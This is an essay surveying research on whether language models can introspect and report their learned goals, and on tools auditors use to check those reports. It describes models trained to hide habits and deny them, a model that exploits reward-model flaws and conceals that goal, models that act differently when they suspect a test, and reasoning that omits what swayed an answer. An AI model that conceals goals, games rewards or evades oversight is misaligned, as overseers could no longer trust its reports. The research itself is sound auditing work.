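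### Outsiders who do as well

A report can be accurate and depend on the reporter's state without requiring special access to that state. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, which controls how random their word choices are. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) found that a model could write a sentence and then say whether its temperature was high or low. They considered this a lightweight form of introspection.

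*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) argues for a stricter definition, under which a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation. The temperature reports fail this test. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model usually reported a high temperature when it had to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it had to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. Another model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well.

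Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise the same problem for experiments in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers have computed from its activations. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the input predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. When the researchers made the labels arbitrary, so that they could no longer be predicted from the words, Llama did little better than it would have by always choosing the most common label.

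Models may also have less control over their internal states than earlier work suggested. Aoki and colleagues had models repeat one fixed sentence 50 times and try to raise a score. The models weren't told that the score measured something in their activations, such as how positive the sentence seemed. The measured positivity drifted upwards even when the scores were random. Some comparisons showed real control, but the effects were small and varied between models.

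Concept injection passes the test of privileged access if the third party sees only the text, since the text contains no trace of the injection. It might not pass if the third party could also read the activations, because a one-line program could flag unusually large ones. For strong injections, that program might be more reliable than the model and use less compute.

### Strange prompts and injected thoughts

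Singh and colleagues argue that introspection requires more than privileged access. Everything a language model does depends on its hidden activations. When it judges whether a review is positive, it uses an internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody would call this introspection. They therefore add a condition called *second-order computation*, which requires the report to come from a meta-representation, such as "my normal state has changed". The one-line alarm would not meet this condition, even if it were always right.

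Singh and colleagues also tested what the models detect. In Lindsey's test, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where the experimenter injects a concept, so a model can get every trial right by detecting only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which they used an odd prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

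Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B both passed the original test. When the only choices were an injection or nothing, they often labeled the odd prompts as injections. The researchers then added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama did little better than guessing and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also failed.

This shows that success in the original test doesn't prove that a model can tell an injection from other oddities. It is weaker evidence that the models lack second-order representations, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, because a model could represent its own thoughts correctly and still not know where they came from. The odd prompt was also in plain view, so a model could see without introspection that someone had tampered with the text. The models' failure on such an easy question suggests that they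 may not have understood the choice they were given.

Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in oneself is already a form of introspection. Such a report meets Lindsey's criteria if it depends on an internal change, the model reaches it by an internal route, and it is not merely the injected concept turned into words. Similarly, a woman who wakes up feeling that something is wrong, but can't say whether it is her mood or her stomach, has still learned something about herself from the inside.

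The reply is reasonable as a point about the word "introspection", but it is less convincing if the model has only one mechanism for detecting anomalies, which responds the same way to odd sentences and odd activations. The woman can at least tell that the trouble is in her and not in the room. The tests that ask for a location come closer to showing this ability, because the models had to find the one disturbed part of an otherwise ordinary text. But a model could pass them by picking whichever part stood out, without representing the disturbance as a change in itself.

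Training can make a model much better at detecting injections. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small model to detect them with 100% accuracy and name them with 84% accuracy. But the training did little to improve its performance on other tasks that should draw on a self-model, such as controlling which concepts it represents, so high detection scores can come from a narrow skill.

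### What would decide the matter

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated many of these experiments on a wide range of open models and described the findings as "fairly messy". Other factors, including the way models have learned to talk about themselves as AIs, can explain much of what looks like introspection. Shiller concludes that they generally weaken the case for introspection but don't refute it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, which outsiders cannot test in this way, so Shiller thinks researchers with access now need to show that those models are different.

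That seems like the right place for the burden of proof. The larger Claude models did best in Lindsey's tests, and weaker results from other models don't show that his were mistaken. But the controls that exposed the problems in open models came after his tests, and Anthropic could run them on Claude. The most useful would be the odd prompts, the questions about another model, and the naming test with the injection switched off before the answer.

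Researchers could also ask questions that the model could not answer correctly just because the injected concept had biased its output. After injecting "bread", they could ask whether the thought is about something people eat, and on other trials whether it is about an animal. A model that was only biased towards "yes" would get the animal question wrong, and one that was only inclined to say "bread" would not answer either question.

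Singh and colleagues think that behavior alone cannot settle whether a model represents its own states, and that researchers will also need evidence from inside the model. The gates that Macar and colleagues found are an obvious place to look. If odd prompts suppress them as much as injections do, the gates respond to oddity in general. The most convincing discovery would be a component that researchers could switch off to stop the model from reporting that it was thinking about bread, without affecting how it thinks and talks about bread. Switching the component on should make the model report a thought it was not having.

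Even such a discovery would not settle whether models can detect their own motives. In these experiments, a researcher briefly injects a concept, and the model can detect it because it differs from the model's usual state. A motive that came from training is part of that usual state, so a mechanism that detects unusual activity would not pick it up.

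## Whether language models can report the preferences and goals they have learned

To test whether a model can report a lasting motive, researchers train a preference or habit into it without describing it to the model, then ask the model about itself. They can check the answer against what they trained, whereas psychologists usually can't check a person's account of their motives this way.

### Predicting its own answers

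*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict their own behavior, a simpler task than reporting a motive. A model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should be able to say, in a separate conversation, that the second letter of its answer would be "u". The paper also asked models whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money.

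Models predicted their own answers poorly until researchers fine-tuned them on examples of their own behavior. To check whether the examples alone explained the improvement, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. On new kinds of questions, Llama 3.1 70B then predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers correctly 36.6% of the time.

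*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model could predict itself better than another model can without introspecting, because the two may differ in their training or built-in tendencies. Having each model predict the other partly answers this objection, since neither was simply the better predictor. In a more convincing experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, which also changed how GPT-4o answered other questions. The fine-tuned model's predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%, although it had not been trained to predict its new behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) similarly found that a model's explanations of its behavior changed to match habits it acquired in later training.

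Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves, with some layers working out "Fuji" and later layers picking out its second letter, "u". Ana similarly finds out whether she trusts her sister by thinking about her sister instead of looking inward. The answer is grounded in what the model would have written, because a model that would have written "Everest" would have said "v". But the model needs no representation of itself to do this, so Singh and colleagues count it as privileged access but not as introspection in their stricter sense.

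Self-simulation also has limits. The models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, probably because they cannot compose a whole story internally before answering. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it, a tendency closer to a motive than the second letter of "Fuji" is. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

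### Naming a habit that nobody described

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues studied broader tendencies by fine-tuning models on examples of behavior, such as risky choices, that never described the tendency behind them. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), the models could then describe that tendency. A model asked about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries might answer "Risk-seeking". A model that had learned to write code with security flaws could report, "The code I write is insecure."

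The models had no examples of their choices in their context when they answered, so they were not inferring the habit from a transcript. But fine-tuning may have separately trained them to choose risky options and to call themselves risk-seeking. If so, their reports would be true but would not depend on the preference they describe, and someone could later remove the preference for risk without changing the reports.

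Researchers have also produced the risky choices by adding one fixed vector to a model's activations instead of retraining its weights, and the model still described itself as risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign of an introspective mechanism. I am less sure, because a vector that pushes every answer towards risk could also push the answer to a question about lotteries towards the word "risk". Removing the vector would then change both the choices and the report, even if the model had noticed nothing about itself.

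Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to trivia questions can make it toxic in general. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) did this to GPT-4.1 models and then reversed the effect with further training. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first training than before it or after the reversal. These ratings could serve as a warning, but the same doubt applies to them. A model that has learned to produce harmful text may also describe itself as harmful without drawing on any information about its own behavior.

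### Preferences learned from choices

A model that answers "risk-seeking" could be right by luck or by a general association. Plunkett and colleagues asked for numbers that would be much harder to guess. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom chose between two products of one kind, such as apartments for Macbeth. The products differed on five attributes, each rescaled so that its lowest possible value was 0 and its highest was 1. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the product with the higher weighted sum, as in the simplest model that Morris and colleagues used for people choosing homes.

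Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for size, −60 for ceiling height and 20 for natural light, and two apartments are the same in other respects. Apartment A is large, with high ceilings, and has values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Apartment B has values of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. Their scores on these attributes are

A: (80 × 0.9) − (60 × 0.8) + (20 × 0.5) = 72 − 48 + 10 = 34

B: (80 × 0.4) − (60 × 0.1) + (20 × 0.6) = 32 − 6 + 12 = 38

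Macbeth therefore chooses apartment B. The model was shown the two apartments and the choice, but not the weights. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 such choices for each character, then had the models choose between new products and calculated which weights best explained their choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

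A model that relied on common sense would wrongly report that Macbeth likes high ceilings. The weights the trained models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

After the researchers trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters, the correlations between reported and actual weights for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best results for people describing their own choices. The models' reports also improved for new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on, with the correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. That result is harder to interpret because common sense about what a character would want could guide both the choices and the reports.

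Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning to make Macbeth's choices may have incidentally taught them to describe his preferences correctly.

### When choices come before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside models to find out whether the choices and the reports had a common source. They repeated the experiment with the open Qwen3 models. They left each model's own weights unchanged and trained an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that works alongside them.

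The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good choices before it could accurately report the preferences behind them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the preferences the researchers had given the characters, but the preference weights it reported had a correlation of only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although the researchers had trained the model only on choices.

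At step 1,000, the model acted on a preference that it described poorly, even though nothing penalized honest answers.

The difference seems to come from where the adapter stored the preferences. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer after another, the effects on the choices and reports appeared five or six layers earlier in the step-3,000 version than in the step-1,000 version. The preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the layers that put things into words to use it. A preference stored later can still affect the choice between A and B.

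They tested this on a smaller model with 40 layers, which had never learned to report accurately when they trained an adapter on all its layers. When they trained the adapter on only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the model still learned to choose well, and its reports became much more accurate. When they trained it on only later layers, the model's reports had almost no relationship with its choices, or a negative one. So the improvement did not come merely from training fewer layers.

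Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of grounding that wouldn't require anyone to read the reports. Starting from the step-1,000 and step-3,000 versions, they trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same examples and chose well, but only the one built on the later version reported accurately. For each part of the newly trained adapter, the researchers estimated how much it contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. They compared the two lists of numbers, a and b, by their *cosine similarity*:

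similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If three parts contribute 3, 1 and 0 to the choices and 0, 1 and 3 to the reports, the similarity is 1 / (√10 × √10) = 0.1. If they contribute 3, 1 and 0 to both, it is 1.

The average was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The reports depended most on layer 38 of 64 in both groups. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The parts that mattered most for one task did more to reproduce the other in the accurate models than in the inaccurate ones. The accurate models also needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

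This is the best evidence I know of that a model's report of a learned preference can be grounded. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are inaccurate. A model could also report accurately by a separate route, and Atkinson and colleagues would call such a model a correct confabulator. The delay between choosing and reporting did not occur in a Gemma model, where accurate reports either developed together with the choices or never appeared. When the researchers let the 32-billion-weight Qwen model write out its reasoning before answering, its reports did not show the same early drop in accuracy.

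The experiment shows that a model can report something that drives its choices, but the model may represent this as a fact about Macbeth instead of a fact about itself. Similarly, a friend who knew Macbeth well could use that knowledge both to choose an apartment for him and to describe his taste, which would not count as introspection.

### Tendencies that nobody put there

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) gave language models a version of Nisbett and Wilson's stockbroker test, which compares accounts of oneself with accounts of others. They measured how often models did things such as lie under pressure, cheat, or abandon correct answers when users disagreed. They then asked each model to predict how its own rates would vary between situations.

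When the models saw only a description of a situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behavior. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior just as well, at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves predicted that behavior even better, at 0.35. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, three of the leading companies' models, showed no clear advantage over smaller models in predicting their own behavior.

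Asking models about themselves, rather than about AI agents in general, mainly made their answers more flattering. They predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves.

Models may have done better in the earlier experiments because fine-tuning had given them a new and unusually consistent habit. Blandfort and Pawar suggest another reason. A model computes its answer to a question while processing it, so it can learn to report something about that answer. But it may never compute how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. That rate results from its weights and doesn't have to appear in its activations at any one time.

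This could be a serious obstacle to reporting motives, but the test was also hard. Daniel might know that he likes being in charge but be unable to predict whether he interrupts more at work or at dinner. Likewise, a model could represent a preference without being able to work out its effects in each situation.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training changed their behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

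### Training models to describe their habits

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained one adapter to make many different models describe themselves. They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B:

1. Make hundreds of copies of the model and fine-tune each to have a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or adding mistakes when asked to fix spelling.
2. Attach the same new adapter to all the copies. Ask each copy whether it has any unusual characteristics, and train the adapter, but not the copy, to produce a correct description of the copy's habit.
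3. Collect the adapter's answers about copies it has not seen, and train it to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.
4. Attach it to a new model with an unknown habit and ask the same kinds of questions.

Since the adapter and the questions stay the same, differences in the answers must come from the models. But the answers might reflect a trace of the fine-tuning rather than the habit itself. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether the answers count as introspection. They think the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has, because even adding a single vector at one layer of a smaller model more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions.

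They tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to compare ways of uncovering hidden behavior. Each model has one of 14 habits, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests or giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and has learned not to admit it. An AI investigator questions the model, with or without an extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the habit is right.

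Shenoy and colleagues report that the investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for a tool that has the model continue many different pieces of text, so the adapter's lead may be much smaller than six percentage points. The adapter on its own gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

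When a model has none of the habits from the adapter's training, the adapter often reports one of them anyway. A correct description is therefore more useful to investigators as a lead than as a finding.

The adapter worked less well on habits that were part of a model from the start. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two of the AuditBench habits. When they added a habit after training the adapter, it described the habit in 22% to 26% of its answers. When the model already had the habit before they trained the adapter, the rate was 8% to 10%, up from zero before the training. This is more encouraging than the injection experiments, because the adapter could sometimes report something that was part of the model's usual state.

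### What training against disclosure does

Many of the AuditBench models readily admitted their habits at first. To make the models harder to investigate, Sheshadri and colleagues collected conversations in which a model had confessed, rewrote its answers without the confession, and trained the model on the new versions. The models then confessed much less often but kept their habits. Training that also penalized the original confessions reduced confessing more than training on the rewritten answers alone.

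This training seems to have changed mainly what the models said, since the adapter could still get a correct description from most of them. The failure came at the step of a report where the reading should have been put into words. The models apparently kept the information, so this isn't self-deception in Trivers's sense. After such training, a model's denial that it has a habit is almost no evidence that the habit is absent.

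Some models had learned their habit from documents that described them as having it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. Those trained on the documents were easier to investigate and confessed to the habit more often, even after being trained not to disclose it, perhaps because they already had the words to describe it.

Steering a model toward honest answers does not solve the problem. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered models' activations in a direction associated with honesty, the models often reported faults they did not have. The investigator's success rate fell from 35.5% with no tool to 22.3% with this one.

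*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tries to separate describing a model from speaking as that model. The researchers gave a model a second channel, called an observer, that answers questions about the assistant. They trained the observer on questions whose answers came from samples of the assistant's behavior that the observer could not see. In one example, the assistant kept repeating a false claim when a user questioned it, but the observer could recover information that the assistant would not reliably report.

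Ordinary training may also unintentionally discourage disclosure. In one set of tests, Blandfort and Pawar found that when models were asked about a particular named model, they denied that it would misbehave, even if it was a different model. When asked about AI agents in general, they gave more informative answers that varied with the situation. So a model may avoid an unflattering answer even when it knows enough to give one.

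### Sixteen habits and no goal

Each AuditBench model has a single habit, but a motive usually produces many, so Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on a model with 52 related habits, which Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a separate program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Sheshadri's team reused documents from an earlier study about 52 supposed flaws in such programs, such as giving higher scores to answers that include needless decimal places or end with film recommendations. They trained a model on the documents, then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and finally to conceal that it was doing so.

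Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and two without it. But it never reported the goal that tied the habits together, which was to get high scores from a reward model. Similarly, Daniel might admit that he interrupts people, volunteers to chair every meeting and rewrites other people's plans, but never say that he likes being in charge.

I don't think this shows that models in general can report habits but not the goals behind them. The adapter had learned from models with known habits, and the correct answers described what a model did, not why. Most of those models had only one habit, so the adapter had little or no practice in finding a purpose shared by several habits. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. One of the 52 supposed flaws was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit such flaws affect a chatbot's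 behavior.

Before the concealment training, when a user asked about its odd use of numbers and its film recommendations, the model correctly attributed both to biases in the reward models used in its training. Afterwards, it said that it found the number format helpful and that the recommendations were valuable. The earlier answer rules out the simplest version of a general gap, in which the model could never describe the goal.

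But its earlier explanation may not have been grounded. The model had read documents about these flaws and cited a supposed University of Oxford study of them, so it may have repeated what it had read, much as Moran's patient accepts her analyst's account of what she believes. The explanation would then be correct, but the model would not have found the goal by examining itself.

It is also unclear whether the model has one goal or a large collection of habits. It exploited some flaws it had read about but never practiced exploiting, which suggests it had learned something more general than separate habits. The researchers found an internal pattern that was active during many of the habits and while the model read the documents about reward models. But a rule like "do what the documents describe" could produce the same behavior, and the pattern also responds to chemistry.

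Shenoy and colleagues could test the explanations separately. They could attach the adapter to the version of the model from before the concealment training. If the adapted model then named the goal, concealment was probably the main obstacle. They could also train a new adapter to name the goal in models whose habits all serve one. The training should also include models whose habits are unrelated, because an adapter that invents habits would probably invent goals too.

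*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to studying models whose habits nobody chose. The researchers collected 213 fine-tuned models published by other people, measured how fine-tuning had changed their responses to harmful requests, and trained adapters to describe the changes. The adapters also worked to some extent on new models and new kinds of harmful request. Because a change in behavior is visible from outside, the researchers could get correct answers for training by comparing each model with the original. They could not do the same for a goal that arose by accident, because different goals can produce the same behavior and nobody would know which one was correct.

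## How others can read, check and understand a mind's report

When a goal arose by accident, nobody knows in advance what it is, so a listener has to check a report of it against other evidence. People do this all the time. When Daniel says he chairs the tennis club to be useful, his friends can compare that with how he behaves in meetings. Researchers can compare a language model's report with its behavior too, and they can also record everything the model computed while answering.

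### What friends can judge

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) asked 165 people to rate their own personalities, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. She expected people to judge themselves more accurately than others would on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, but less accurately on traits that everybody wants to have, such as intelligence.

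To find out who was right, she needed measures that did not depend on anyone's opinion. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the participants took an IQ test and held a group discussion with no appointed leader. They also gave a two-minute speech in front of a stern experimenter on what they liked and disliked about their bodies. Observers then watched the videos for signs of nervousness, such as fidgeting hands.

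Vazire described the results in *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), a National Humanities Center essay. People judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, while the friends judged intelligence and creativity more accurately. The two were equally accurate about talkativeness and assertiveness. Friends gave more flattering ratings than people gave themselves, but ranked people more accurately. For example, adding 15 points to everyone's IQ would not change their ranking.

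Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues later compared 448 Austrian pupils' test scores with the pupils' ratings of themselves and with ratings by two classmates (*The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity*, 2018). Among 14-year-olds, classmates' ratings of verbal ability correlated with the scores at 0.26, and the pupils' own ratings at only 0.08. For managing one's own emotions, the pupils' ratings correlated at 0.37 and the classmates' at 0.02. Unlike Vazire's participants, these pupils judged their own creativity at least as well as others did (0.34 against 0.22). However, they had an advantage because they rated themselves straight after each test.

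Daniel's friends can therefore probably tell as well as he can how often he takes over a discussion. These studies give less reason to trust their judgment of whether he enjoys it. If they notice something he has missed, telling him may not help much, since Vazire found that small amounts of feedback had little effect on how people saw themselves.

### Having a copy and understanding it

Engineers can copy a model's weights and activations exactly, which nobody can do with the state of Daniel's brain. They can send the copy to a colleague and run the model again from the same point with one thing changed. The colleague has the model's whole state but may still not know what the model was thinking about, because the state is an enormous list of numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to activity in the human brain, which is also hard to read.

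Giving the numbers to another copy of the same model doesn't solve the problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) inserted an activation from deep inside a model into the input of an identical copy, and the copy produced nonsense. The copy computes numbers like these whenever it runs, but it had never received them as input. Similarly, a perfect duplicate of Daniel would know no more about Daniel's motives than he does.

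The researchers therefore trained copies to translate. An autoencoder is a system that squeezes its input into a more compact form and then tries to rebuild the input from that. In a *natural language autoencoder*, the compact form is a passage of English. It works like this:

1. Run the model on a text and record its activations at one position, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Call this list of numbers h.
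2. Give h to the *verbalizer*, a copy of the model that receives h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a short description.
3. Give the description, and nothing else, to the *reconstructor*. This is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from, and it turns the description into a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Measure the distance between h and ĥ. Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

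Both copies need preliminary training before the main training. Claude reads many snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

The score is the share of variance that the rebuilt activations explain:

score = 1 − (average squared distance from h to ĥ) / (average squared distance from h to the mean activation)

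Suppose an activation has only three numbers, 4, 2 and 1, and the mean activation is 1, 1 and 1. The squared distance between them is 3² + 1² + 0² = 10. If the reconstructor produces 3, 1 and 2, the squared distance from the real activation is 1² + 1² + 1² = 3, and the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1, and a reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0.

The scores were around 0.3 to 0.4 after the head start, and the fully trained autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. These scores measure how much of a state is lost when it is put into words, which nobody can measure in people. But a poor reconstructor would lower the score even if the description were excellent.

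### What the descriptions told auditors

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the user had written anything that plausibly suggested it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

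In another case, researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result, and a separate method of tracing causes inside the network supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture anything that drives behavior. They told Opus 4.6 that even numbers would earn a reward, then a user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so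 the description had apparently captured a belief that influenced the choice. But the original behavior was fragile and did not appear in the public version of the model.

The most relevant test for hidden motives used a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was similar to the model with 52 habits that hid its goal, which was to get high scores from a reward model. According to Anthropic, an AI investigator using the autoencoder found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The autoencoder did little to help the investigator find more habits, but it helped connect a habit to the goal behind it. Introspection adapters had the opposite result on the model with 52 habits, revealing 16 habits but never the goal.

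The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had learned from the same documents about reward models and might have been repeating them. However, a verbalizer trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. If the verbalizers had only been repeating what they had learned, the choice of layer should have mattered less.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used models that had learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which described it in words. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models.

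Auditors also want to know whether a model suspects that they are testing it, since it may then behave better than usual. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never expressed it. The rate was 26% for a set of ordinary programming problems and below 1% for real conversations. It fell or stayed the same when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected if the descriptions reflect what the model believes.

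The researchers read 50 random positions in each response and counted the response if at least one description mentioned a test, so these percentages do not measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested. On a test that tempted Claude to commit blackmail, this method found less suspicion than Claude had openly written down.

### False descriptions with good scores

The descriptions often include false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several positions. Removing a true claim lowered the score more, on average, than removing a false one, but false claims did not become rarer with training.

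These checks all concern the text the model was given, which anyone can read. A false claim about what the model was thinking would be much harder to catch, because nobody can look that up.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on a smaller model, gives more cause for concern. The researchers started one verbalizer on sensible guesses about each text, as is usual, and another on absurd guesses, such as that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, the second autoencoder rebuilt the activations nearly as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even with the sensible start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6%.

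The reconstructor may need only a consistent code. If "dogs" always stands for recipes, it can rebuild a recipe's activation from a description of dogs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for secret codes by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French, which lowered the scores only slightly. But a code in which whole ideas stand for other ideas would still work after translation.

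According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers validate the autoencoders they release with the same score they train them to improve, and that score would not reveal such a code. A description could then identify without explaining, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests, much as a passport number identifies a person without describing her. A high score alone is therefore no reason to believe a description. The results on Claude are better than this problem suggests, perhaps because the models are larger, and the discovery of the faulty Russian training data was not an accidental product of a code.

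Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the errors with extensions that, among other things, let the verbalizer use several layers and positions at once. They also found that long training can make an autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks, even though performance on every task improves early on. The reader does not have to be a copy of the model it reads. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a compact model with 4 billion weights read the activations of larger models better than readers matched to those models.

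An *activation oracle* answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model believes someone is testing it. Its developers train it on questions with known answers, for example about instructions hidden in a prompt. But a question can suggest its own answer, as an analyst's question can to a patient. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded questions to their oracles, the scores shifted by about 10%. One oracle was asked why a model had answered as it did in a test about bypassing electronic locks, and it made up a reason involving memorable brand names. A verbalizer's unprompted mention of Russian is therefore better evidence than an oracle's agreement when asked about it.

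### Written reasoning as testimony

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is much easier to read than activations. Some of it is part of the work as well as a report on it, because a model can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step, much as a person uses scratch paper.

A model's written reasoning can still omit what influenced its answer. In experiments published in 2025, researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored one answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, but its written reasoning often didn't mention the hint. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also didn't mention the position of the stockings, but they explained their choices afterward, while the models wrote their reasoning before answering. Bazzani and Mossing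 now use hints to test autoencoders by checking whether the autoencoders' descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute does not think other methods can fully replace visible reasoning yet.

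An omission is therefore weak evidence that something played no part, and that evidence gets weaker as models need to write down less. But what a model does write can be strong evidence. If it writes that it plans to mislead a grader and then does so, an auditor has good reason to take the statement seriously, especially if nobody trained it to write such things.

### When developers train the testimony

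Developers train models on what to say about themselves, which is a particular problem for statements about consciousness. If a company rewards its chatbot for saying that it has no feelings, the chatbot will say so whether or not it has any. A company selling artificial companions might reward the opposite answer. In either case, the answer reflects the company's preferences.

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake, and many people think this depends on whether it can feel anything. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, without rewarding any particular answer about consciousness. Researchers would then ask the models about consciousness and see whether the answers were consistent across contexts and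 between similar models. Perez and Long hoped that a model that had learned to describe itself accurately would also do so on questions nobody can check.

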